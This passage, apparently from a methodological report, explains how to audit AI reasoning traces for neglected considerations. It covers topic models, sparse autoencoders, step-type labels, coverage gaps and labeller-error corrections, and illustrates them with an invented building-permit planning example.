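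To use this method on traces, the planning office would have to cluster sentences or short passages instead of whole traces, because k-means puts each item in exactly one group and a trace may cover ten subjects. A topic's share is then the fraction of a trace's sentences that fall in the topic's group. The office would also have to change Clio's privacy threshold, which hides groups with too few users or conversations and would therefore remove the rare considerations an audit is looking for.

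Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. They wrote questions, Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the tool sorted the answers into categories. The results depended on how the researchers worded their questions. They had tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of more casual conversations, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The planning office can read its own traces, so it should test its questions on them.

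### Letting a model propose the categories

A language model can also invent the categories. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, used this idea to find out how the reasoning of two models differs. Their method, the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy, works as follows:

1. An annotator model reads two traces on the same question, one from each model, and describes how they differ.
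2. It marks those features in traces on other questions, which turns each trace into a row of numbers.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell from the numbers which model wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a new trace wrong, the annotator compares that pair and proposes more features. This normally continues until 20 rounds in a row add nothing.

The researchers collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and programming questions. They gave the models code names so that the annotator could not rely on prior knowledge of them. When two models differed substantially in size, origin or specialism, the classifier identified which model produced a trace 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse when the models were close in size.

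Because the list of features was open-ended, the method found habits a researcher would be unlikely to list in advance. One model, whose developers had trained its reasoning only on programming, responded to 20% of the mathematics problems by writing a Python function. The features also had some bearing on accuracy. When the team edited small models' traces to add helpful habits and remove harmful ones, accuracy on a science test rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models but fell for the fourth.

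Chen and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete, because the process can stop once it has enough features to tell the models apart. The method also finds only differences, which is a more serious limit for an audit. If both models ignore permits, no pair of traces will differ on permits, so the annotator will have no reason to propose them. The office could compare failed and successful traces on the same project instead of comparing two models, but it would still miss any consideration absent from all the traces.

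### Finding features that go with an outcome

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that searches a whole corpus for features that predict an outcome. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns a long list of features and reconstructs each text's embedding from only a few of them. Because a text is usually about only a few things, the features often match recognisable ideas.

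A regression then selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes what the texts with each feature have in common. The team tried this on news headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of the 60 descriptions the method produced, 45 had a statistically significant relation to the outcome, compared with at most 24 for rival methods. For example, reviews that mentioned food safety problems had lower ratings.

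Suppose the planning office uses failure as the outcome and gets the description "mentions paperwork that has not arrived". The description is only an approximation of the feature, so it may predict failure less well. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on the loss:

gap for the description ≥ gap for the feature − (1 − m) ÷ q

The gap is the difference in failure rate between traces with and without the feature, or between traces that do and don't fit the description. *m* is the smaller of two shares: the share of traces fitting the description that have the feature, and the share of traces with the feature that fit the description. *q* is the smaller of the share of all traces that lack the feature and the share of all traces that don't fit the description.

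If the feature's gap is 15 percentage points and *q* is 0.9, a description with *m* = 0.95 keeps a gap of at least 9.4 points. With *m* = 0.8, the possible loss is 22 points, so no gap is guaranteed. The office should therefore test each description on new traces. It should also allow for the number of features it tests, because about 50 of every 1,000 useless features will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes combining this kind of search with statistical tests designed for many features.

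Much of the same team later argued in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering subjects than for measuring them. They cite an evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet sounds happy, in which classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's internal numbers directly. The team attributes this to information lost in the reconstruction. For the office, it makes sense to first use an autoencoder or a topic model to discover that permits are a subject, then have a labeller mark each sentence about permits.

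### Why the average share misleads

Suppose the office has done this and finds that permits take up 2% of the words in its 10,000 traces, averaging over traces.

| Invented example | Traces | Average share about permits |
|---|---|---|
| No permit pending | 7,500 | 1% |
| Permit pending | 2,500 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 2% |

The 2% depends as much on the mix of projects as on the model. If only one project in ten had a pending permit, the same behaviour would produce an overall share of 1.4%. The office should therefore compute the share on the *relevant cases*, those in which a given consideration ought to be weighed. Here they are the 500 projects with a pending permit.

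Most of the relevant traces never mention permits, even though the average share on those projects is 5%, five times the share elsewhere. Permits take up 12.5% of the words in 1,000 of these traces and none in the other 1,500. In a 400-word trace, 5% would be 20 words, enough for a sentence noting that the permit might be late, but a trace of that length would typically have either about 50 words on permits or none. The office should report both the share of traces that mention permits and the share of words permits take up in those traces.

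The analysis should also check how the traces that omit the permit are distributed across projects. If each project has two traces that discuss the permit and three that don't, the omission is partly chance, and a few reruns would usually produce a trace that discusses it. If the model discusses permits in all five traces for 200 projects and in none for the other 300, something in the files probably prompts it, such as a separate page listing permits.

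Methods that search for features can also fail if they treat all cases alike. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) tested this in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* by planting known differences between two sets of summaries of Congressional bills. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the sets, the original HypotheSAEs approach recovered the planted differences with an F1 score of 0.23, the same as a baseline that gave the language model arbitrary examples. Comparing texts only within the same topic and giving more weight to rare topics raised the score to 0.53.

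A feature can also be linked to correct answers in one group and wrong answers in another, so that the effects cancel out overall. For example, long discussions of permits might go with correct answers when a permit is pending, but with wrong answers when it has already arrived, because they then distract from the real risk. Xu and colleagues' second method allows each feature to have a different effect in each group, and it was the only method in their tests to recover such differences.

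### Combining topic and tone

A topic's share of the text doesn't show whether the words about permits are warnings or dismissals, so the office also needs to measure their tone. Central bank researchers now measure both topic and tone sentence by sentence.

Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023), in *Fed Transparency and Policy Expectation Errors*, rejected LDA for this purpose because researchers can't tell it which topics to find. It might combine inflation and the labour market, which they wanted to keep separate. Instead, analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York labelled about 2,350 sentences by topic and tone. Three people labelled each sentence, and the team discarded sentences without a majority label. A language model trained on the labels then classified the rest of the corpus. It could assign a sentence to one or more of five topics, or to none.

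The classifier was 98% accurate for inflation and 88% accurate for financial stability on sentences held back for testing. Financial stability had the lowest F1 score of the five topics, at 0.75, although it mattered most in 2008.

The team calculated how often each topic came up and the average tone of the sentences about it. They then tested whether these measures, taken from transcripts and staff documents that were still secret at the time, would have improved the market's interest rate forecasts. Using the text reduced the forecasts' mean squared error by 40% to 50% in the two periods when the Federal Reserve was cutting rates, 2000–2003 and 2007–2008, but did not help when rates were rising.

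The frequency and tone of discussion about financial stability were among the most useful measures in 2007–2008. They contributed little during 2007 but became important in early 2008, around the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns. This suggests that the committee reacted to the crisis faster than investors expected, rather than foreseeing it.

Fischer and colleagues also tried to predict the contents of the transcripts from the published minutes. While the Federal Reserve was cutting rates, predictions from the minutes understated how often members discussed financial stability by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point at other times. Summaries of a model's reasoning could have the same weakness.

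In *A Large-Scale LLM Analysis of Central Bank Communication*, Gregarek, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier built by the International Monetary Fund to more than 25 million sentences from 171 central banks, the oldest dating from 1800. The classifier labels each sentence's topic, sentiment and intended audience, and whether it is forward-looking or backward-looking. They point out that more coverage of financial stability can mean either more warnings or more reassurance. Their index subtracts the number of warning sentences from the number of reassuring ones and divides the result by the total of both. A reasoning trace with six reassuring sentences about a permit and two warning sentences would score (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5.

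The IMF team trained its classifier on only 840 labelled sentences, over half of which experts or a language model had written for the purpose. The team tested it on another 360 real sentences. With about 20 topics, the test set averages 18 sentences per topic, too few to tell how well the classifier recognises rare topics.

Guerrieri D'Amati and Hassall combined topic, tone and tense to find which parts of the Federal Reserve's minutes surprised investors. They scored each sentence 1 if it was hawkish (pointing to higher interest rates), −1 if dovish (pointing to lower ones) and 0 if neutral. They multiplied the score by each topic's share of the sentence, and made a second version that counted only forward-looking sentences. They then measured how bond markets moved in the hour around each release. The minutes contain no new decision, so a price change in that hour suggests investors learned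 something from the text.

Some topics repeatedly surprised investors in the same direction. When forward-looking language about inflation was one standard deviation more hawkish, yields on two-year government bonds rose by an average of 0.8 basis points (0.008 percentage points). Forward-looking language about interest rates tended to have the opposite effect, especially while rates were near zero. The researchers attribute this to investors repeatedly expecting rates to rise too soon, then revising their expectations after reading the minutes.

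These effects are small, and all the text measures together explained only 4% to 6% of the movement in bond yields. The study measures what readers learned from the minutes, so it can't show what the writers neglected. Hawkish language about inflation and hawkish language about interest rates moved yields in opposite directions, so separating topics can reveal a signal that an overall tone score would lose.

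### How topic measures go wrong

LDA usually starts from random values, so running it again on the same texts can produce different topics. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data also learn different features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). The Open Taxonomy was more consistent, since lists of features from five random starting points became similar after enough rounds. The office should repeat its own analysis at least five times and check how often a permit topic appears and how much that topic's share changes.

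The shares are estimates even within one run. Guerrieri D'Amati and Hassall allowed for this by drawing many plausible values of the shares and repeating their regression for each. This makes the stated uncertainty more realistic, but it doesn't cover the chance that a model with 11 or 15 topics would have divided the subjects differently.

Topics can also reflect how a text is written or what kind of task it concerns. In the Warwick model, the most likely words for "industrial production" include "November", "July" and four other months, so the topic may partly capture the way the minutes report statistics. Chen and colleagues found a model that repeatedly checked whether its answer was in the required format. These checks would show up as a topic but have no bearing on the problem. In the building example, traces about hospitals might mention inspections often and also fail often, because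 hospitals are hard to build. Discussing inspections would then seem to predict failure even if it did no harm. As with words of doubt, the office can check this by comparing traces on the same project.

The worst problem for an audit of blind spots is that a large topic can absorb a rare consideration. In a model with 12 topics, the average topic accounts for more than 8% of the words. Permits, at 2%, would probably end up in a "paperwork" topic with contracts and insurance. If that topic took up 15% of every trace, a trace about a missing permit would look the same as one about an insurance form, and the results would not reveal the 1,500 traces that never mention permits. LDA also gives every topic at least a tiny share of every text, so it cannot show directly that a subject is absent.

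Labelling sentences directly avoids this, but small errors add up over a long text. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 1% of unrelated sentences as being about permits. If its errors are independent, a 20-sentence trace that never mentions permits has an 18% chance of at least one false mark. At that rate, about 270 of the 1,500 traces that never mention permits would seem to discuss them. If a trace has only one marked sentence, a person should therefore read that sentence.

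## Labelling the kinds of steps in the reasoning

Step labels record what the model is doing at each point in a trace, such as reading the file, planning, calculating, checking or backtracking from an earlier idea. Topic labels record what the trace is about, so a sentence can have one of each. For example, "The permit is still pending" and "If the permit arrives in May, the concrete work moves to November" are both about permits, but the first is a reading step because it repeats the file, and the second is a calculation.

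Using both labels helps an auditor find dangers that a text mentions but never connects to its conclusion, as happened with housing at the Federal Reserve. If every sentence about permits in a trace is a reading step, the model probably noted the missing permit and then worked out a schedule without accounting for it.

A kind of step can also be missing altogether. For example, the model may never recheck its schedule before answering. A missing kind of step can count as a blind spot under the same conditions as a neglected consideration.

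### Choosing a list of step types

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* uses eight types of reasoning step. Seven come from the work of Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of video of people thinking aloud as they solved mathematics problems. The researchers added the eighth, answering, for AI models.

| Type | What the sentence does | Invented building example |
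|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates what the file contains | "The contract gives 1 October as the opening date." |
| Analyse | Explains or infers, without calculating | "The frame cannot start until the foundations are finished." |
| Plan | Announces the next step | "Next, work out when the roof will be on." |
| Implement | Carries out the step | "Twelve weeks from 1 April is 24 June." |
| Explore | Tries an idea without committing to it | "Maybe the crew could start indoors first." |
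| Verify | Judges a result or method | "That matches the contractor's own plan." |
| Monitor | Comments on progress, with little content | "Hmm, this is getting confusing." |
| Answer | Gives the final answer | "The project will finish on time." |

Other lists divide the same text differently. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) used the six levels of a well-known educational classification: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Under this scheme, repeating a question word for word is labelled remembering and paraphrasing it is labelled understanding, whereas both are reading on Schoenfeld's list.

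Both lists began as descriptions of human thinking. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) built their list from model output instead. They had GPT-4o-mini label nearly 7,000 steps without a fixed list to choose from, then merged the labels by hand into 13 types.

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) uses software to find the types. The software collected 5,464 three-word sentence openings that recur across many traces, such as "wait let me", and grouped them by meaning into seven types. The method is fast, but one type includes "let me think", "let me check" and "let me verify", so its labels can't show whether a trace lacks a check. An auditor needs a list with a separate type for any step that might be missing.

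The labeller also has to recognise that type reliably. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy*, GPT-5 agreed with people on 86% of 7,067 sentences, but it did worst on monitoring. Of the 445 sentences that people had labelled as monitoring, GPT-5 labelled 322 the same way and 53 as verifying, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 133 as verifying. The two labellers would therefore report different amounts of checking in the same traces.

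### Turning labels into numbers

The simplest measure is the share of a trace's sentences that belong to each type of step. Suppose a trace has ten sentences, in which the model reads twice, calculates twice, checks once, calculates twice, checks once, reads once and calculates once. Reading makes up 30% of the sentences, calculating 50% and checking 20%.

Shares ignore the order of the steps. A *transition table* counts how often each type follows each other type:

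| From | To reading | To calculating | To checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Calculating | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model moved twice from calculating to checking. That is 22% of the nine transitions, but 50% of the four that start from calculating. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy* uses the raw counts, which tend to be higher in longer traces. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues divide by the total number of transitions, and *The Tell-Tale Trace* divides by the number that start from the same kind of step.

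The trace ended on a calculation the model never checked, but this table doesn't show that. If answering is a separate type of step, the table will include a move from calculating straight to answering.

The next step is to test which of these numbers predict a correct answer. The usual tool is *logistic regression*:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the answer is right, each x is a feature such as the share of checking steps, and each w is the weight the regression gives that feature. Eight step types produce 64 possible transitions and eight shares, and with only 500 traces, an ordinary regression on that many features would fit noise. A *penalised* regression reduces this risk by adding a penalty for large weights. The common version, Lasso, minimises the prediction error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), and a larger λ sets more of the weights to exactly zero.

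Researchers usually standardise the features first, so each weight describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature. With a weight of 0.41, that increase multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5, which would raise a 60% chance to 69%. A step with a weight of zero may still matter, because when two features rise and fall together, Lasso may keep only one of them.

### Which steps go with right answers

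*Schoenfeld's Anatomy* applied this method to 500 traces from five open models on competition mathematics. These are some of the largest weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Exploring, then monitoring | +0.41 |
| Exploring, then analysing | +0.31 |
| Reading, then verifying | +0.27 |
| Answering, then verifying | +0.22 |
| Exploring, then answering | −0.41 |
| Exploring, then verifying | −0.45 |
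| Share of exploring | −0.54 |

Checking was associated with right answers when it followed reading or a proposed answer, and with wrong answers when it came immediately after a tentative idea. The researchers suggest that, after a tentative idea, the model was testing something it had not yet worked out. However, the contrast between monitoring and verifying after exploration depends on the distinction the labellers found hard. The study also reports no test on new traces. It does not compare traces on the same problem, so a large share of exploring steps may just mean the problem was hard.

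Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used 9,132 traces from seven models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model on each benchmark. Without this balance, a regression could score well by detecting the writing of a strong model. Moving from applying a procedure to evaluating had the highest positive weight, at 0.18, while going back and forth between analysing and evaluating was associated with wrong answers.

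The two studies agree less than they seem to. Lasso gave a weight of zero to implementing followed by verifying, the pair on Schoenfeld's list closest to applying followed by evaluating. Analysing followed by checking had a weight of +0.07 in one study and −0.12 in the other. The studies used different definitions, models and problems, so neither result refutes the other, but an auditor could not safely reuse either set of weights. Both studies found that longer traces were more often wrong.

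Adding step types to length improved predictions only a little. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues measured this with the *AUC*, another name for the AUROC used earlier for words of doubt, on which guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.613 with length alone and 0.676 with the step features added. The share of answers classified correctly rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%.

Lee and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the result. Suppose a problem about a building project has three correct traces and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong trace. If the correct trace gets the higher score in four of those pairs, the AUC for that problem is 0.67.

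Using only the order of the seven step types, their method had a within-problem AUC of 0.701 across six benchmarks, with the highest, 0.801, on AIME, a mathematics competition. With only the first half of each trace, the overall AUC was still 0.664. Using only the share of backtracking gave 0.594, and asking the model to judge its own trace gave 0.512, barely better than guessing.

Part of the 0.701 may come from recognising which model wrote a trace rather than from recognising good reasoning. The traces on each problem came from 12 models of differing ability, and a classifier that used step patterns and sentence openings identified the model 80% of the time. A stricter test would compare right and wrong traces from the same model on the same problem.

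The pattern also changed with difficulty. Lee and colleagues subtracted the share of steps that hedge, hypothesise or backtrack from the share that move the argument forward. On problems that more than two thirds of the models solved, this gap averaged 44 percentage points in right traces and 7.5 in wrong ones, and it predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.76. On problems that fewer than a third solved, the AUC was 0.48, about the same as chance. An auditor who calibrated a warning on easy projects could therefore find it useless on hard ones.

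### Patterns that reverse between comparisons

*The Tell-Tale Trace* shows how misleading a comparison between models can be. Its models had to decide whether a logical formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. The researchers first compared wrong traces from one model with right traces from another on the same formulas. They then compared wrong and right traces from a single model. These are the results for OLMo2-13B, with Qwen3-14B as the other model:

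| Measure | OLMo wrong / Qwen right | OLMo wrong / OLMo right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checking | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| Return to recent step patterns | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.74 |
| Variety in which step comes next | 0.44 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.34 |
| Share of backtracking | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.01 |

In the first comparison, failure seems to involve too much checking and repetition and too little variety. In the second, all three differences reverse. OLMo usually checks more than Qwen, so the first comparison mostly reflected a difference in style between the models.

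Comparing right and wrong traces from the same model did not produce a single pattern either. Wrong traces had less variety than right ones in Llama3-8B but more in Llama3-70B and OLMo. They were longer in both Llama models and shorter in OLMo. Wrong traces had slightly less checking in all three models, but the difference was statistically significant only in OLMo.

The clearest recurring difference was that wrong traces contained more backtracking. It made up 3.9% of sentences in Llama3-8B's wrong traces and 2.1% in its right ones, compared with 1.8% and 0.6% for Llama3-70B, and 3.2% and 0.9% for OLMo. Lee and colleagues also found more backtracking in wrong traces overall, using different models and labels.

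Backtracking doesn't necessarily cause errors, since a model that has made a mistake has more to go back over. Training it to stop would only remove a useful warning. Backtracking also usually doesn't mean that a model has reconsidered its approach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 1,294 instances in answers to graduate-level science questions, and classed 85% as rechecking a single fact or calculation and 1.6% as a change of strategy. The planning office's model could recheck its dates several times without checking for anything else that might delay the building.

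### When the needed kind of step is missing

Some of the formulas in *The Tell-Tale Trace* could not be satisfied. A model can show that a formula is satisfiable by finding one set of values that works, but to show that it is unsatisfiable, the model has to rule out every possibility, usually by splitting the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. Llama3-70B often skipped this search and instead tried some values, checked a few parts of the formula and wrongly concluded that the values worked.

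The researchers reran the model on the problems it had failed, using a prompt that asked for cases and contradictions. This corrected 44 of 52 wrong answers, compared with 6 of 52 when they just asked the model to try again. The share of sentences in which the model searched for contradictions also rose, from 6.6% to 11.0%.

The result suggests that the model could perform a step it had been skipping. But the prompt also included the sentence "This formula may be UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), and every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so some of the gain may have come from that hint. A fairer test would include satisfiable formulas, to see whether the prompt makes the model reject those too.

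The building example has a similar imbalance. One serious obstacle is enough to predict a late opening, but a prediction of "on time" requires the model to look for all the likely obstacles. If it only draws up one plausible schedule and checks the arithmetic, its trace will contain planning, calculation and checking but not the most important step, the search for obstacles. None of the published lists has a type for "looks for reasons the project could be late", so the office would have to add one.

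### What carries over to a new model

Step labels seem to transfer fairly well to other models and benchmarks. Belkhiter and colleagues trained a small classifier on one model's traces to sort steps into those that build an answer, those that evaluate it, and everything else. On traces from other models and benchmarks, its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three groups, was between 0.76 and 0.88. This average can be high even if the score for one group is low, so people who check a sample of labels from a new model should still look at each group separately.

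Models also tend to take these steps in the same broad order. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy* and Zoumpoulidi and colleagues both found that models mostly read and interpret early, calculate in the middle and check towards the end. In the correct traces that Belkhiter and colleagues studied, the right answer was available after about a third of the steps on average, and checking became much more common after that. Stopping the models once this shift appeared cut the text by 20% to 50% on standard benchmarks with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on harder problems. Much late checking may therefore confirm an answer the model already has, so a lack of late checking on an easy problem is weak evidence of a fault.

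The amount of each kind of step varies with the model, the task and the training, so an auditor can't use a fixed percentage to judge how much checking is enough. In Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' data, evaluation made up 9% of steps in one model and 26% in another. Phi-4-reasoning had an unusually high share of remembering, partly because it kept restating its planned answer and the required format at the end. Qwen3-32B spent 11% of its text on verifying for competition problems and 56% for primary-school ones, according to *Schoenfeld's Anatomy*. Training a small model with one method for shortening traces reduced its verifying text from 1,131 tokens per trace to 170.

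The link between steps and failure also has to be measured again for each model. Even with warning thresholds set separately for each model, *The Tell-Tale Trace* flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers before they appeared, but only 36% of Llama3-70B's. It did not report how many right answers the same thresholds would flag.

The planning office could reasonably start by testing whether failed traces contain more backtracking than correct ones. The evidence for this pattern comes from benchmarks in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science, so the office should confirm it by comparing right and wrong traces on the same building projects. Even if the pattern holds, a planner could not use it, or the doubt score, to identify which fact the model had overlooked.

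## Finding considerations that are missing

Counts of words, topics and steps describe only what the traces contain. If the planning office's model never wrote about permits, permits would not appear among its topics, however many traces the office analysed. Listing everything absent would not help, because the traces also omit many irrelevant subjects, such as the price of coffee. To tell a neglected risk from an irrelevant subject, the office needs a standard from outside the traces. This standard is a *reference list* of the considerations an auditor would expect a competent reasoner to raise in a case.

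AI models also have trouble noticing what is missing from a text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. The models of that time did surprisingly badly. The researchers suspect that attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to each other, has nothing to focus on where text is missing. Newer models may do better, but an auditor usually has no complete original to compare with a trace.

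Some researchers ask for omissions without using a reference list. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) has a prompt that tells an AI labeller to find "the smallest omission" in a medical answer that could cause even very slight harm. Every answer leaves something out, so the labeller will probably find a fault in most of them, and not always the same fault. These faults can be candidates for a reference list. To measure how often the model neglects permits, the office should instead have the labeller answer the same question about every trace: "Does this trace say that the pending permit could delay the project?"

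### Where the list can come from

| Source | Main advantage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who don't know the outcomes | They judge each case on what people knew at the time | Risks outside their experience |
| Professional checklists | Their writers had no stake in the audit | New risks and unusual cases |
| Other models' traces | They are cheap and cover a lot | Anything all the models overlook |
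| The same model's successful traces | They show what this model can think of | Anything it never thinks of |
| Reports on past failures | The risks in them have caused real harm | Risks that have not yet caused a failure |

The closest precedent for an expert list is *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, specialists in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The researchers then used the criteria to check models' reasoning traces, or summaries of the traces where developers hide them.

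Even careful experts leave things out. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had 11 models write their own lists for the same dilemmas, then compared these with the experts' lists on the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have most to add. Across all comparisons, 5,748 items appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the experts'. The extra items may not all be important, but the result is a good reason to combine sources and let experts strike out what doesn't matter.

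Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, combined sources in this way for 100 medical cases, which they adapted from real requests for a specialist's advice. Eight models proposed 17,278 possible actions, good and bad, which a physician merged into 4,249 with the help of AI. Three physicians then independently rated each action. This method combines the models' breadth with the experts' judgement, but if all eight models overlooked an action, it probably never reached the experts.

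Checklists, by contrast, cover standard cases well and unusual ones poorly. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) has 60 medical scenarios and uses published guidelines to decide what a good answer should contain. In one scenario, a patient who takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and no doctor who will prescribe more. Guidelines recommend reducing the dose gradually, but none validates the ten-day schedule in the reference answer.

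When a model gets the same task right on some runs and wrong on others, comparing them can reveal considerations missing from the failed runs. Transluce, a research organisation, suggests making this comparison in Docent, its tool for reading transcripts. The office could do this for any project with both right and wrong answers. If the successful traces mention contaminated soil and the failed ones don't, soil becomes a candidate for the list. The successes may be luck, so planners should still judge whether the candidate belongs there.

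Past failures are a good source of risks to check for, but readers tend to notice mistakes in the written reasoning more than omissions. Of the nine error types that Abdollahi and colleagues found in failed traces, only skipped program statements and missing verification clearly describe something left out.

### What all the models overlook

A list built from other models' traces will miss any risk that none of them mentions. Adding more models may not help much if they learned from similar texts, and different models agreed closely in the football forecasts.

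*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared single models with councils of several models working together on questions about eye care. Councils gave fewer harmful answers, but omissions made up 60.4% of their harms, compared with 44.5% for single models. The most capable single models gave harmful answers 33.2% of the time, and councils of such models about 19%. If omissions made up the same shares of harms for these models as for all models, councils reduced harmful omissions from about 15% of answers to 11%, and other harms from about 18% to under 8%. This is probably because models in a council can see and correct each other's false statements, but won't correct an omission they all share.

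Different models have partly different weaknesses. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one provider's models reviewed their own work. But at least one source for the reference list should not depend on AI. The planning office could use the city's permit checklist, its records of late projects and the judgement of experienced planners.

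### Raised, weighed or merely named

Next, the office has to decide what counts as covering a consideration. A yes-or-no question about mentions would detect only the first of the three forms of neglect seen at the Federal Reserve. Three labels work better:

| Label | Question for the labeller | Invented trace |
|---|---|---|
| Merely named | Does the trace refer to the permit without saying that it could affect the opening date? | "The file contains a contract, a budget and a pending permit application." |
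| Raised | Does the trace say that the permit could affect the opening date? | "The permit might hold things up." |
| Weighed | Does the trace work out how the permit affects the forecast, or give a reason for setting it aside? | "If the permit comes in May, the concrete work moves into winter, so an October opening is unlikely." |

The labeller gives each trace the highest label it qualifies for and quotes the passage that justifies the label. A trace can be labelled "weighed" even if its reasoning is poor, so a planner would still have to judge whether its reason for setting the permit aside is good enough.

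The instructions also need a rule for indirect references, such as "once the paperwork is done". The AI labeller that Wu and colleagues used could mark an action as not addressed, partially addressed or fully addressed. It often scored an action as an omission when the answer only implied it.

The wording of the list matters just as much. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the experts' items in *MoReBench* were more specific than the benchmark's own rules allowed. Rewriting those items more generally raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points for the same answers. For the office, "says that the permit could arrive late" is a fairer item than "says that the fire department needs eight weeks to approve the plans", which would make many good traces look incomplete.

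### Calculating the coverage gap

The *coverage gap* for a consideration, k, is how often it should appear in the relevant cases, minus how often it does:

coverage gap(k) = expected rate(k) − observed rate(k)

The office must decide which cases are relevant from the files, not from what the model wrote about them. In the invented example, the relevant cases are the 500 projects with a pending permit. Experienced planners work through a random 100 of them without seeing the outcomes or the model's traces, and raise the permit in 90. The labeller finds that the model raises or weighs the permit in 1,000 of its 2,500 traces on the 500 projects. The expected rate is 90% and the observed rate is 40%, a gap of 50 percentage points.

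The expected rate is below 100% because a competent planner may sometimes have good reason not to mention a permit. It is also an estimate, and with 90 out of 100, the true rate among such planners could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

The planners and the model must do the same task, since people and models both cover more when someone asks for a list. Zhu and Lazar measured how much of the experts' content each model covered, both when it wrote a list of criteria and when it simply analysed the dilemma:

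| Model | Writing a list | Analysing the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

If the office compared a planner's checklist with the model's ordinary working, part of the gap would come from the difference in tasks. The planners should therefore also make a forecast and write out their reasoning.

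Asking the model for a list is still a useful separate check. If it lists permits for most of the files but raises them in only 40% of its traces, it can evidently identify permits as a possible cause of delays. Either permits don't affect its forecasts, or they do without appearing in the traces. The lists may look more complete than they are, though. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the AI judge gave credit for quite general items.

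### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

A labeller can miss a passage about permits or see one that isn't there. *Sensitivity* is the share of traces with the feature that the labeller marks correctly, and *specificity* is the share of traces without it that the labeller correctly leaves unmarked. The observed rate mixes correct and false marks:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

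Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the office's labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 41.2%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 48.8. The correction is small because the labeller's mistakes nearly cancel out. It misses about 103 traces that raise the permit and wrongly marks about 74 that don't.

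For rare considerations, the correction can change the conclusion. If the labeller marked contaminated soil in 6% of traces, the true rate would be only 1.2%, since most of the marks would be false. If the specificity were 93%, the formula would give a negative rate, so the estimates of the labeller's accuracy are not precise enough for such a rare feature.

The expected rate needs the same correction if the same labeller produced it. In the example, people read the planners' notes, so the 90% needs no correction. If the AI labeller had read them with the same error rates and found 90%, that would imply a true rate of 100%, and the gap would be 58.8 points.

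The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. Those mistakes remain in the data when the office later tests whether neglect predicts failure.

### Tools that ask every trace the same question

Several free tools can put one question to thousands of transcripts. One is Inspect Scout, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. Meridian Labs explains that Inspect Scout's basic unit is a *scanner*, which in its simplest form is a prompt that looks for a yes-or-no condition. Docent works similarly. By default, its AI judge returns "match" or "no match" with an explanation that cites the transcript. Transluce shows how to replace those two labels with others, such as the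 three above.

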